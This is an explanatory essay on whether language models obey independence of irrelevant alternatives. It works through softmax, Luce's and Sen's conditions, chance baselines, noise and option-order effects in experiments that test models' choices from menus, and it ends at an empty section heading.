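# Independence of irrelevant alternatives in language-model choice: how often models violate it, and why choosing from a set is harder than comparing two options

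## Menus, choices and how a language model picks an option

In choice theory, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on which other options are available. Language models often violate it. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on simulated office decisions. In one, the model had to screen a job applicant who had five years of Python experience at a mid-size fintech firm and had attended a coding bootcamp, but had no computer science degree. When the options were "hold" and "phone screen", the model chose "phone screen". When "reject" was added for the same applicant, it chose "hold", so an option it didn't choose changed its choice between the other two.

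One reversal could be a quirk of one prompt, so the first question is how often language models behave this way. The second is why they seem to do so much better at comparing two options than at choosing from a longer list. *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, which tested four open-source models as film recommenders, calls this gap a "pairwise–set-based dichotomy".

### Menus and choice functions

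A menu is the set of options offered in one question. Choosing one option from a menu of two is a pairwise choice, and choosing one from a menu of three or more is a set-based choice. The job-screening test had five possible actions (reject, hold, phone screen, technical interview, fast-track), which give 26 menus of at least two options: ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and the full set.

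A choice function is a table that lists the one option a chooser would pick from each menu. The definition doesn't require the rows to be consistent with each other. With three options there are three pairs and one triple, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible tables. A chooser who has a fixed ranking and always takes the highest-ranked option available can produce only six of them, one for each way of ordering the three options. GPT-4o-mini's two answers rule out all six, because a ranking that puts "hold" first among the three must also put it above "phone screen" when only those two are offered.

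Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, treat an AI agent as a choice function of this kind, but drop the usual requirement that the choice come from the menu, since an agent may misinterpret the request. For example, a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization may get one from a political science journal. In their model, the agent has a fixed ranking but applies it to its own interpretation of the menu, which may leave out some options or add others. The only constraint is that adding options to a menu never removes any from the agent's interpretation of it.

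That could explain the job-screening case if the model ranked "hold" above "phone screen" all along but overlooked "hold" when only two options were listed. But by the constraint on interpretations, it would also overlook "hold" on a menu where "hold" is the only entry, and would recommend something else. This seems implausible for a model that could pick "hold" from a list of three.

### From a prompt to a pick

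A language model receives the instructions, the case and the whole list of options as one stretch of text, called a prompt, and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reduces the choice to a single token. Its prompt describes two investment portfolios, A and B, by expected return and standard deviation, and ends with "I choose Option", so the next token is the choice.

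For that next token the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The score is called a logit, and here the logits of the labels "A" and "B" are the ones of interest. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the pick is. Because the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, tokens that are not on the menu can also get some probability. Buchanan and Foster found that this probability was very small in most of their twelve models, but Llama 3.1 70B assigned about a quarter of its probability to tokens other than the option labels.

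Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits are 2.00 for "phone screen" and 1.15 for "hold", and that leakage is negligible. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39 and 3.16, so the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30. Halving the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap between the scores and raises the probability of "phone screen" to 0.85, while doubling it to 2 lowers that probability to 0.60. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the option with the highest logit practically every time. A temperature of zero therefore hides any change in probability that leaves the same option on top. If a change of menu lowered the probability of "phone screen" at temperature 1 from 0.70 to 0.55, for example, an observer at temperature zero would see the same pick before and after.

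Softmax gives exactly the same choice probabilities as a procedure economists will recognise, which adds random noise to each logit and picks the option with the highest total. The noise is drawn independently for each option from the Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and scaled by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster use this equivalence to treat a model's logits as its utilities and the temperature as the size of the noise.

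Comparing two options across menus requires a measure that does not change merely because a new option takes some of the probability. The odds between two options are the ratio of their probabilities, so probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 give odds of 2.33. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0.85 here and is measured in nats. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds equal the difference between the two options' logits, 2.00 − 1.15.

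| Probabilities of the two options | Odds | Log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 9.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99.00 | 4.60 |

If a third option is added and takes 20% of the probability, in equal proportion from the other two, their probabilities fall from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.56 and 0.24. The odds between them are still 2.33.

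### Why softmax does not guarantee independence

Within one prompt, softmax does protect the odds between two options from everything else on the list. The same sum stands under P(a) and under P(b), so it cancels when one divides the first by the second:

P(a) / P(b) = exp((uₐ − u_b) / T)

Under softmax, the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on their own logits. If a programmer took the logits from a three-option prompt, removed one option and recomputed the probabilities, the other two would keep exactly the same ratio. This doesn't guarantee that language models satisfy independence, because removing an option from the prompt itself can change the logits of the other two.

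Adding an option to a menu can change a language model's scores (logits) for the existing options, because the new option has to be written into the prompt and the model computes the scores from the whole prompt. In Buchanan and Foster's two-option template, the opening line refers to two options and the instruction allows only the replies A or B. Adding a third portfolio requires a new line to describe it and new wording in the opening line and the instruction. Any of these edits can change the scores of A and B, even though their descriptions stay the same.

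If x is the old prompt and x′ the new one, the log-odds between a and b at a temperature of 1 change from uₐ(x) − u_b(x) to uₐ(x′) − u_b(x′). Independence holds if these two differences are equal. Both scores may rise or fall by the same amount, but softmax does not ensure that they do. In the invented example, adding "reject" might lower the logit of "phone screen" from 2.00 to 1.60 and raise that of "hold" from 1.15 to 1.90, with "reject" at −1.00. The probabilities become 0.41 for "phone screen", 0.56 for "hold" and 0.03 for "reject". The log-odds of "phone screen" against "hold" fall from 0.85 to −0.30, so adding an option that is almost never chosen has reversed the pick. Buchanan and Foster likewise distinguish fixed odds within a single prompt, which follow from the formula, from fixed odds across a two-option and a three-option prompt, which have to be tested.

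Removing an option can also change the odds between those that remain. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put questions from the World Values Survey to language models, illustrates this with "How important is family in your life?" When "not at all important" is among the answers, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". When that answer is removed, the model might give them 75% and 15%, even though the removed answer had hardly any probability. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" fall from 12 to 5, a drop of 0.88 nats in log-odds. The direction is also surprising, because removing an option frees up probability and one would expect "very important" to gain a little from it.

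*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) gives some evidence that the prompt is responsible. The researchers had two small models sort texts into categories and tracked the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then scales the scores into probabilities. Adding an option typically moved its odds by 0.01 to 0.03 nats. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the researchers listed all the options in the prompt and obtained the probability of each option's name. Adding one option moved those odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats. They attribute the instability to the option list being part of the prompt. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the prompt's effect, but the gap is very large and in the direction the algebra predicts.

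Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that it was pronounced in small models answering knowledge questions and nearly absent in models that reason at length first. This bias complicates tests of independence because adding an option at the top of a list moves every other option down a place, and a change in choice caused by the new order can be mistaken for an effect of the added option itself.

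Models that reason before they answer also complicate the one-step picture. An option's probability is then an average over all the reasoning the model might write first. Suppose half of those texts make "phone screen" 95% likely and the other half make it 45% likely. Overall it is 70% likely, which again gives odds of 2.33, but no single pair of logits has a gap of 0.85. The menu can also affect the outcome twice, first through what the model writes about the options and then in the final pick.

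Models increasingly reason before they choose, though not all do. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot switch off that model's thinking, while OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* lists no reasoning as the default for that model. Experimenters can no longer always control temperature. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. If a provider also hides the logits, the only way left to estimate a choice probability is to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

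### Where models choose from lists

Recommendation is the most obvious use of language-model choice. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) describes systems that generate suggestions directly from a prompt, in a field that includes films, shopping, education and career planning. When the prompt lists the candidates, that list is the menu, and it may change with what is in stock that day.

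Language models also judge other systems' output. A judge often compares only two answers, but it may have to rank more. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has a model rank slates, or sets of recommended items shown together, by how well they would suit a user. Pairwise judgments are easy to collect and combine into rankings, but using such a ranking to predict a choice from a longer list assumes some form of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

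In classification, the menu is a set of category labels. Rajput and colleagues studied Jev, a commercial service that takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. A bank might use it to route customers' messages; one of the study's test sets has 77 categories of banking request. Jev's customers set thresholds on these probabilities, log them and compare them from one call to the next. These uses depend on a probability of 0.70 meaning the same thing after someone adds a 78th category.

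Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software, an agent's model receives the names, descriptions and input fields of the available tools and selects one to call. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, examined the records of 367,174 tools and found 169 named send_email, with 78 different sets of input fields among them. An agent's menu can easily contain several tools that do the same job, and it changes whenever someone connects another server.

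Shopping agents are in a similar position, except that sellers and platforms have a commercial interest in what the menu looks like. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models each buy one of eight products on a mock shopping page. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. To separate the influence of price, ratings and position, they fitted a conditional logit model, as Li and colleagues did for tools. This is the softmax formula again, but each option's score does not depend on the other options, so it assumes independence. The assumption matters little while every menu has the same eight products, but forecasting what the agents would buy if a ninth were added requires knowing whether it holds.

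## Three conditions that share the name independence of irrelevant alternatives

Three different conditions are called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a finding about one need not carry over to the others. Allouah and colleagues' model of shopping agents assumes the first, a condition about probabilities that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s. The job-screening reversal violates the second, a condition about single choices that the economist Amartya Sen called alpha. The third comes from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting and concerns how a group should combine its members' rankings.

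### Arrow's condition on group rankings

Arrow asked how to turn the rankings of several people into one ranking for the group. His condition requires the group's order of any two options to depend only on how each member orders those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) puts this as a comparison between two profiles, where a profile is a list of everyone's rankings. If every member orders x and y the same way in both profiles, the group must also order x and y the same way in both. The entry uses these two profiles as an example:

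| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| Second profile | B, A, C | C, A, B | B, C, A |

The two profiles differ only in where voters rank B. In both, voter 1 prefers A to C, while voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so Arrow's condition requires the group to order A and C the same way each time. Majority voting on the pair does this, since C wins by two votes to one in both cases. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, violates the condition, because A and C tie on three points each in the first profile but C beats A by three points to two in the second.

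The menu in this example is always A, B and C. Arrow's condition compares different preferences over the same options, whereas tests of language models compare the same model's choices from different menus. Arrow's condition also concerns rules for combining several rankings, so it does not apply to a single model's choices. If a developer merged the rankings of several judge models into one, the condition could apply to the merging rule, but not to the models.

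Arrow himself may have started the confusion. He motivated his condition with the example of a candidate who dies after polling, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But the natural reading of the example is that the voters' preferences stay the same while the menu loses an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example does not seem to illustrate Arrow's condition. It cites Hansson, who argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another one, and Bordes and Tideman, who disagreed.

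The word "irrelevant" is questionable here too. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion* (Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński, 2024) shows that in several settings, knowing how voters rank the other options helps estimate which of x and y has the higher social welfare.

### Contraction consistency for single choices

Contraction consistency requires a chooser that picks x from a menu to pick x from every smaller menu that still contains it. If c(S) stands for the pick from menu S, the condition is:

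if B is part of A and c(A) is in B, then c(B) = c(A)

John Nash used a version of this condition in his 1950 theory of bargaining, and Herman Chernoff used another in 1954 for statistical decisions. Choice theorists usually call it alpha, the name Sen gave it.

Suppose a model picks "hold" from "reject", "hold" and "phone screen". It must then pick "hold" over "phone screen" and "hold" over "reject" when it sees only those pairs. It remains free to pick either "reject" or "phone screen" from that pair, because "hold" is not an option there. When "reject" is added to the pair of "hold" and "phone screen", the model may keep its pick or switch to "reject", but it may not switch from one of the old options to the other. A test that counts every change of pick as a violation therefore overstates the number of violations.

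A chooser that always picks exactly one option and satisfies contraction consistency on every menu behaves as if it had a strict ranking. We can find the ranking by offering it all the options, listing its pick, removing that option, and repeating until none are left. For any menu S, let x be the member of S that is highest on the list. The chooser picked x from a menu that contained all of S, because the other members of S come later on the list. Contraction consistency therefore requires it to pick x from S as well, so the list predicts its choice from every menu.

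The converse also holds, because a chooser that always takes the highest-ranked option available will still take it when some of the others are removed. So for single picks on complete data, a chooser satisfies contraction consistency exactly when its choices follow a strict ranking.

When a chooser may name several options as equally good, alpha alone does not guarantee that the choices fit a preference relation. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) report in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* that Sen showed such choices fit one exactly when they satisfy both alpha and a further condition, gamma. Gamma requires that an option named from each of two menus also be named from the two menus combined. When the chooser picks only one option, alpha already implies gamma. If x is the pick from both menus and y is the pick from the combined menu, y must belong to at least one of the two original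 menus. Alpha then makes y the pick from that menu, so y must be x.

Sen's beta also concerns ties. If a chooser names both x and y from a menu, then after options are added to that menu it must name both or neither. Someone who would accept either "hold" or "phone screen" from the pair, but only "hold" once "reject" is available, satisfies alpha and violates beta. A chooser that names exactly one option from each menu cannot violate beta, because the condition applies only when the chooser names at least two. To test beta on a language model, an experimenter would have to let it name several options, for instance by asking for every acceptable option instead of the best one.

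### Luce's condition for probabilities

Luce's condition requires the ratio P(a | S) / P(b | S) to be the same for every menu S that contains both a and b. If no probability is zero, this is equivalent to a formula:

P(i | S) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ, with the sum over the options j in S

Each vᵢ is a positive number, the strength of option i, and does not depend on the menu. The formula implies the condition because the sum cancels from the ratio, as it does in softmax. To show that the condition implies the formula, let vᵢ be the probability of option i on the menu of all options. If ratios never change, the probabilities on any smaller menu are proportional to these strengths. Since the probabilities must also add up to one, each equals the option's strength divided by the sum of the strengths on that menu.

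For example, strengths of 7 for "phone screen", 3 for "hold" and 2.5 for "reject" give probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 when only the first two are offered, and 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 when all three are. Luce originally wrote his axiom in terms of two steps. The probability of picking "phone screen" from the three must equal the probability of picking either "phone screen" or "hold" from the three, 0.80, times the probability of picking "phone screen" from those two alone, 0.70. The product is again 0.56.

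Probabilities of zero need separate treatment because the ratio of zero to zero is undefined. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) therefore adds a second part to the axiom, which requires that an option never chosen from a menu is still never chosen when more options are added to that menu. This is contraction consistency again, applied to the set of options with a nonzero chance of being chosen.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, prove that a chooser satisfies Luce's axiom exactly when two things hold. First, the options with a positive probability satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which amounts to alpha and beta together. Second, when the menu shrinks, those options that remain keep their old probabilities, scaled up to add to one. Luce described his axiom in 1977 as the natural probabilistic form of Arrow's principle. Cerreia-Vioglio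 and colleagues connect it to the principle in Arrow's papers on rational choice, not to his condition on group rankings.

For language models, the temperature therefore largely determines which condition an experiment tests. At a temperature of zero, only one option on each menu has a positive probability, barring ties, so there are no ratios to compare and Luce's axiom reduces to contraction consistency. At any higher temperature, softmax gives every option some probability, so the set of possible picks is always the whole menu, which satisfies contraction consistency. The model can then violate Luce's axiom only if the ratio between two options' probabilities changes from one menu to another.

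If a model satisfies Luce's condition, its most probable picks also satisfy contraction consistency, because the option with the greatest strength is the most probable on any menu. The reverse doesn't hold, since the odds can shift without changing which option is most probable. Rajput and colleagues found this pattern in Jev, the commercial classifier. Every kind of option they added moved the odds between the correct label and its rival by more than the run-to-run noise. But on the banking messages, adding an unrelated, random or similar label changed the top choice only 5–6% of the time. Read literally, that count also includes cases where the added label became the top choice, which contraction consistency allows.

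### Random utility and regularity

In a random utility model, the chooser ranks the options, but the ranking can vary between occasions. On each occasion, the chooser draws a utility for every option from a distribution that does not depend on the menu, then picks the available option with the highest utility. Any chooser that satisfies Luce's condition fits such a model, because adding independent Gumbel noise to a fixed utility of ln vᵢ for each option produces exactly Luce's probabilities.

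Many random utility models do not satisfy Luce's condition. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a system guesses a person's favourite pet. Half of all people like dogs and half like cats, so "dog" and "cat" each have a probability of one half when they are the only options. If "feline" is added, dog lovers still pick "dog", while cat lovers, who are indifferent between "cat" and "feline", split evenly. The probabilities become one half, one quarter and one quarter. The odds of "dog" over "cat" have doubled, a shift of 0.69 nats, although nobody's tastes have changed. Luce's formula with equal strengths would instead give each option one third. The economist Gérard Debreu raised a version of this objection to Luce in 1960. The same probabilities arise without ties if half of the cat lovers slightly prefer "cat" and the other half slightly prefer "feline".

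Only some forms of the random utility model imply independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the pet example shows. Buchanan and Foster write that the model implies it, which is true of the form they use if the utilities stay the same from one prompt to the next.

Regularity is weaker still, requiring only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already on the menu. Every random utility model satisfies it, because in any draw where a has the highest utility among a, b and c, it also has the highest among a and b. The probability of choosing a from the larger menu therefore can't exceed the probability of choosing it from the smaller one. Dasgupta, in *Contraction Consistent Stochastic Choice Correspondence*, treats regularity and alpha as special cases of one general condition on shrinking menus, which makes sense because this argument applies contraction consistency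 to each draw.

With three options, a chooser that satisfies regularity on every menu always fits some random utility model. An example of regularity without random utility therefore needs a fourth:

| Menu | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Any two options | 1/2 each |
| {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} or {a, c, d} | 1/2 for a, 1/4 for each of the others |
| {b, c, d} | 1/3 each |
| {a, b, c, d} | 1/4 each |

No probability in this table rises when an option joins the menu, so regularity holds. Suppose a random utility model produced the table. Then a beats b in half of all draws, and it beats both b and c in half of all draws, so whenever a beats b, it also beats c. By the same reasoning, it also beats d. So a should beat all three in half of all draws, but its probability on the full menu is one quarter.

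A violation of regularity is therefore stronger evidence of menu dependence than a change in odds, because it rules out every random utility model. The World Values Survey illustration in *Measuring the Machine* violates regularity because adding the option "not at all important" raises the probability of "very important" from 75% to 84%. No population of respondents with fixed rankings could produce this increase, because anyone who picks "very important" from the longer list would also pick it from the shorter one.

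### Transitivity and pairwise cycles

Transitivity concerns only pairs. If a chooser picks a over b and b over c, it must also pick a over c. If it picks c over a, the three choices form a cycle.

If a chooser picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, it must violate contraction consistency when it chooses from all three. Whichever option it picks from the three, the condition requires it to pick that option from every pair containing it, but a loses to c, b loses to a, and c loses to b.

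Transitive pairwise choices do not guarantee contraction consistency, as the job-screening case shows. GPT-4o-mini picked "phone screen" over "hold" when offered only those two. Suppose it would also have picked either of them over "reject". Its pairwise choices would then be transitive, with "phone screen" first, "hold" second and "reject" last. But it picked "hold" when offered all three, which violates contraction consistency.

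Of the 24 possible choice functions for three options, six contain a cycle and so violate both transitivity and contraction consistency. Another twelve have transitive pairs but violate contraction consistency, because the option they choose from all three is not the one that wins both of its pairs. The remaining six satisfy both conditions. A test of pairs therefore misses 12 of the 18 inconsistent choice functions, and a chooser that answered at random would satisfy transitivity more often than contraction consistency.

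So when a study records a model's choice from every pair and every triple, contraction consistency fails in at least as many triples as transitivity does. Part of the gap between pairwise and set-based consistency therefore follows from the definitions, and any chooser that is not perfectly consistent would show either a gap in this direction or none. The gap need not mean that long lists are harder for models.

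This inequality depends on counting by triples. Some studies may instead compare the pick from a triple with each of its three pairs and report the share of comparisons that fail. Suppose that every triple contains a cycle, so that transitivity and contraction consistency both fail in every triple. If the pick from the three is a, the pair of a and b agrees with it, the pair of a and c contradicts it, and the pair of b and c doesn't test it, because a is not in that pair. Only one comparison in three fails, and a reader who compared this 33% with a transitivity failure rate of 100% would wrongly conclude that contraction consistency fails less often. The inequality can also fail if a study takes its pairs and its triples from different items, or skips some of the menus.

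A random utility model can produce a cycle in the most frequent pairwise picks. Suppose we draw one of the three voters in the first profile above at random each time and let that voter choose. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B two times in three, and B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. Each choice still comes from a strict ranking, so this is a random utility model. A language model whose most frequent pairwise picks cycle could therefore still have random utilities that don't depend on the menu. It could not satisfy Luce's condition, under which A beats B more than half the time only if A has the greater strength, because a cycle would require A to have greater strength than itself.

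### Which condition a language-model test uses

Experiments that record only which option a model picked, like PrefGraph's, test contraction consistency. Those that record probabilities usually test Luce's condition. Rajput and colleagues name it, and *Measuring the Machine* in effect tests it by checking whether the relative probabilities of the remaining answers stay the same. Buchanan and Foster test a narrower version, in which the third portfolio always has a lower expected return and a higher risk than the other two. Luce's condition covers every possible added option, so a model could pass their test and still violate the condition when the new option closely resembles one of the old ones.

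Some studies ask for a full ranking instead. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) had models rank four answers to a question, removed one answer, had them rank the remaining three, and compared the orders. Although it uses rankings, this does not test Arrow's condition, because there is only one ranker and the menu changes. It is stricter than contraction consistency, which concerns only the first place. The study scores the similarity of two rankings as 1 − d/2n, where d is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other and n is the number of answers ranked. With three answers, exchanging two neighbours takes two edits and gives a score of 0.67, whether the exchange is between first and second, which changes the model's choice, or between second and third, which does not.

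The rankings in that study changed most when the researchers removed the correct answer. If a model had ranked that answer first, it lost its top choice, and contraction consistency does not restrict what it should pick next when only the menus with and without that answer are compared. The largest effects may therefore include many cases that a test of single choices would not count as violations.

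Even within one study, scores for different conditions may not be comparable. Buchanan and Foster report that their models were perfect or nearly so on transitivity but weaker on independence. Their transitivity index for a triple of portfolios is 1 or 0, and depends only on which option is more likely in each pair. Their independence index is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the odds shift in nats. A shift of half a nat lowers this index from 1 to 0.76 even if the model's preferred portfolio stays the same. A shift of that size would change the transitivity index only if it changed which option in a pair was more likely. The difference between the two scores therefore comes partly from the models and partly from grading transitivity on the direction of preference and independence on its strength.

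## What a violation rate measures: noise, chance and option order

A model that picked uniformly at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples and a reversal in 33% of tests that add a third option to a pair. These rates differ even though the model picks at random in both tests, so a violation rate means little unless it is compared with the test's chance level. The rate also depends on how much the model's picks vary between identical calls and on the order of the options.

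### Chance levels

A random chooser is equally likely to produce any of the 24 choice functions for three options. Six of these contain a cycle, so a random chooser produces a cycle 25% of the time.

Suppose an experimenter offers a model two options, then offers the same two with a third. A model that chooses at random picks the new option a third of the time, which contraction consistency allows. It also switches from one old option to the other a third of the time, so its reversal rate is 33%. If the experimenter discards the trials where the model picks the new option, because they don't show how it now compares the old two, the reversal rate rises to 50%.

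Other tests shrink the menu. The experimenter records the pick from a long list, removes some of the other options and asks again. Any change of pick is a violation. A random chooser fails 50% of these tests when two options remain, 67% when three remain and 90% when ten remain, however long the original list was. If the experimenter instead expands a pair into a list of n options, a random chooser switches to the option it rejected from the pair with probability 1/n, which is 33% for three options and 10% for ten. So the same random behaviour seems to get worse on longer menus in the first design and better in the second.

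When an experimenter observes choices from all three pairs and the triple, a random chooser violates contraction consistency in 75% of cases, because 18 of the 24 possible choice functions violate it. On such data, a 30% contraction violation rate would therefore be far better than chance, while a 30% cycle rate would be slightly worse.

### Random picks from stable preferences

A chooser can satisfy Luce's condition exactly and still reverse often. Suppose its strengths are 3 for "phone screen", 2 for "hold" and 0.1 for "reject". It picks "phone screen" from the first two with probability 0.600 and "hold" with probability 0.400. From all three, the probabilities are 0.588, 0.392 and 0.020. The odds of "phone screen" over "hold" are 1.5 on both menus, but if the experimenter draws one pick from each menu, the probability of a reversal is:

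0.600 × 0.392 + 0.400 × 0.588 = 0.47

This 47% is well above the chance level of 33%, because "reject" is so weak that the chooser almost always picks one of the two old options from the triple. A reversal rate above chance therefore does not prove a violation of Luce's condition. A better baseline is how often the chooser's answers would differ if it were asked about the same pair twice. Here that rate is 48%, so noise alone can account for the 47%.

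PrefGraph's *LLM Prompt Consistency* includes a similar warning about a model with a stable 80/20 preference between two software packages. If the model chooses between them twice, its picks differ 32% of the time. Over ten choices, it has an 89% chance of picking each package at least once. So a test that fails a model for any contradiction becomes harder to pass the longer it runs, even if the model doesn't change.

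The problem also arises outside research on language models. According to *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), researchers cannot test expected utility theory on random choices without some restriction on the randomness or a model of it. Luce's formula is one such model, and a fixed ranking with occasional errors is another. Suppose a chooser ranks "phone screen" first, "hold" second and "reject" third, but fails to pick the best available option 10% of the time, whether it is choosing from two options or all three. When it errs with all three available, it is equally likely to pick either of the other two.

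It produces a cycle in two ways. It can get only the comparison of first and third wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, or get that one right and the other two wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. That makes 9% in total. On its top pair, it reverses if it errs on the triple in favour of "hold" after choosing correctly from the pair, or errs on the pair and then chooses correctly from the triple:

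0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135

| Test | Uniformly random picks | Fixed ranking with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle among the three pairs | 25% | 9.0% |
| Reversal on the top pair when the third option joins | 33% | 13.5% |
| The same, discarding trials that the new option wins | 50% | 14.2% |
| Any contraction violation across the pairs and the triple | 75% | 26.6% |

This chooser violates contraction consistency almost three times as often as transitivity, although it is equally reliable on the triple and the pairs. Dividing each rate by its chance level removes nearly all of the gap: transitivity violations occur at 36% of their chance rate and contraction violations at 35%. To show that models find longer lists harder, a study would have to find more set-based violations than the pairwise error rate predicts.

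The violation rate also depends on which pair the experimenter starts with. If the experimenter starts with "hold" and "reject" and then adds "phone screen", this chooser reverses in only 5% of tests, because it usually switches to the new option. If the experimenter discards the trials with a switch to the new option, the rate rises to 50%, because the only trials left are those in which the chooser erred on the triple, and its errors favour neither of the old options.

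Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness. PrefGraph's experiment had GPT-4o-mini choose among five Python packages under five system prompts (standing instructions), with 60 menus for each prompt at each of two temperatures. With no system prompt, the choices contained one violation at temperature 0.7 and none at zero, so PrefGraph attributes the violation to noise. With instructions to be cautious, one violation appeared at each temperature, which PrefGraph interprets as a real effect of the prompt. A single violation per condition is weak evidence for either conclusion. A violation that persists at temperature zero may also come from the order in which the packages are listed.

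### Fixed and shuffled orders

A model that ignores the content and always picks the first option listed can pass every consistency test. If every menu lists its options in the order a, b, c, the model picks a whenever a is available and otherwise b, so its choices follow a fixed ranking. If the experimenter shuffles each menu separately, every option is equally likely to come first, and the model's violation rates rise to the chance levels.

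A model that always picks the second option chooses b when offered a and b, in that order. It still picks b if c is added at the end of the list, but adding c at the top moves a into second place, so the model switches to a every time.

| Reversal rate when c joins a and b | c listed last | c listed first | Every menu shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Always picks the second option | 0% | 100% | 33% |

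A fixed option order can hide position bias completely or make it cause a reversal on every trial, while shuffling the order makes the bias look like random inconsistency.

Real models can come close to these extreme cases when the options are equally good. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of identical portfolios, labelled A and B, and scored how evenly each model divided its probability between the labels, from 0 (all on one label) to 1 (an even split). Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1, which corresponds to more than 95% of the probability on one label. Position made much less difference when one portfolio was clearly better, but tests of independence are most likely to produce reversals on close pairs, where position bias distorts choices most.

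Buchanan and Foster remove option-order bias by showing each pair in both orders, which is called mirroring. Suppose a model prefers portfolio a to b by 0.5 nats and gives the first-listed option a bonus of 2 nats. When a comes first, the log-odds of the first option over the second are 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. When b comes first, they are −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. Half the difference between these log-odds is 0.5, which is the underlying preference. The model's most probable pick is the first option in both orders, so recording only that pick would miss the preference.

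The calculation assumes the bonus is the same in both orders. If it were 2 nats for a and 1 for b, half the difference would be 1.0, twice the true preference.

Three options can be listed in six orders, and Rajput and colleagues used all six for every option they added. Four options have 24 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so longer menus require a sample of orders. One compromise is to rotate the list so that each option appears in each position once, which takes only ten orders for ten options. Rotation balances position but not which options are next to each other, because each option follows the same other option in nine of the ten orders.

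### Repeated calls as a baseline

Option order and randomness need separate controls, since a model can be very stable in one respect and unstable in the other. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, measured both effects on 1,700 exam questions with 4 to 32 options. They asked each question eight times with the options in their original order and eight times with the options in different orders, then compared the picks. Each question kept the same set of options throughout.

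Version 1.13 of Jev, the commercial classifier, changed its pick at least once on 15% of the questions across the eight identical calls, and on 41% across the reordered ones. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model, did so on 46% and 51%. Most of Jev's instability therefore came from the order, while most of Qwen's occurred even when the prompt stayed the same. AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, an open imitation of Jev, gave the same answer in all eight identical calls on every question, but lost 23% of its originally correct answers when the order varied. Repeating identical calls would not reveal this model's sensitivity to order.

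Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many picks change. When Song and colleagues reversed the list of options for version 1.14 of Jev, 113 correct answers became wrong, 120 wrong answers became correct, and 176 picks moved from one wrong answer to another. The pick changed on 409 questions, about a quarter of the total, but the number of correct answers rose by only seven. A test of independence must therefore compare the picks on each question across menus instead of comparing overall accuracy.

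A sound design makes three comparisons. Repeating the same menu in the same order measures noise, reordering it measures the effect of position, and adding an option while averaging over orders measures the effect of the menu. Only the third tests independence, and only to the extent that the effect exceeds what noise alone would produce. Rajput and colleagues, for example, found that Jev's top choice on banking messages differed between identical calls 1.0% of the time. Their figure for added labels, whether unrelated, random or similar, was 5–6%, which is small but informative because it exceeds that baseline.

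### Direction and magnitude

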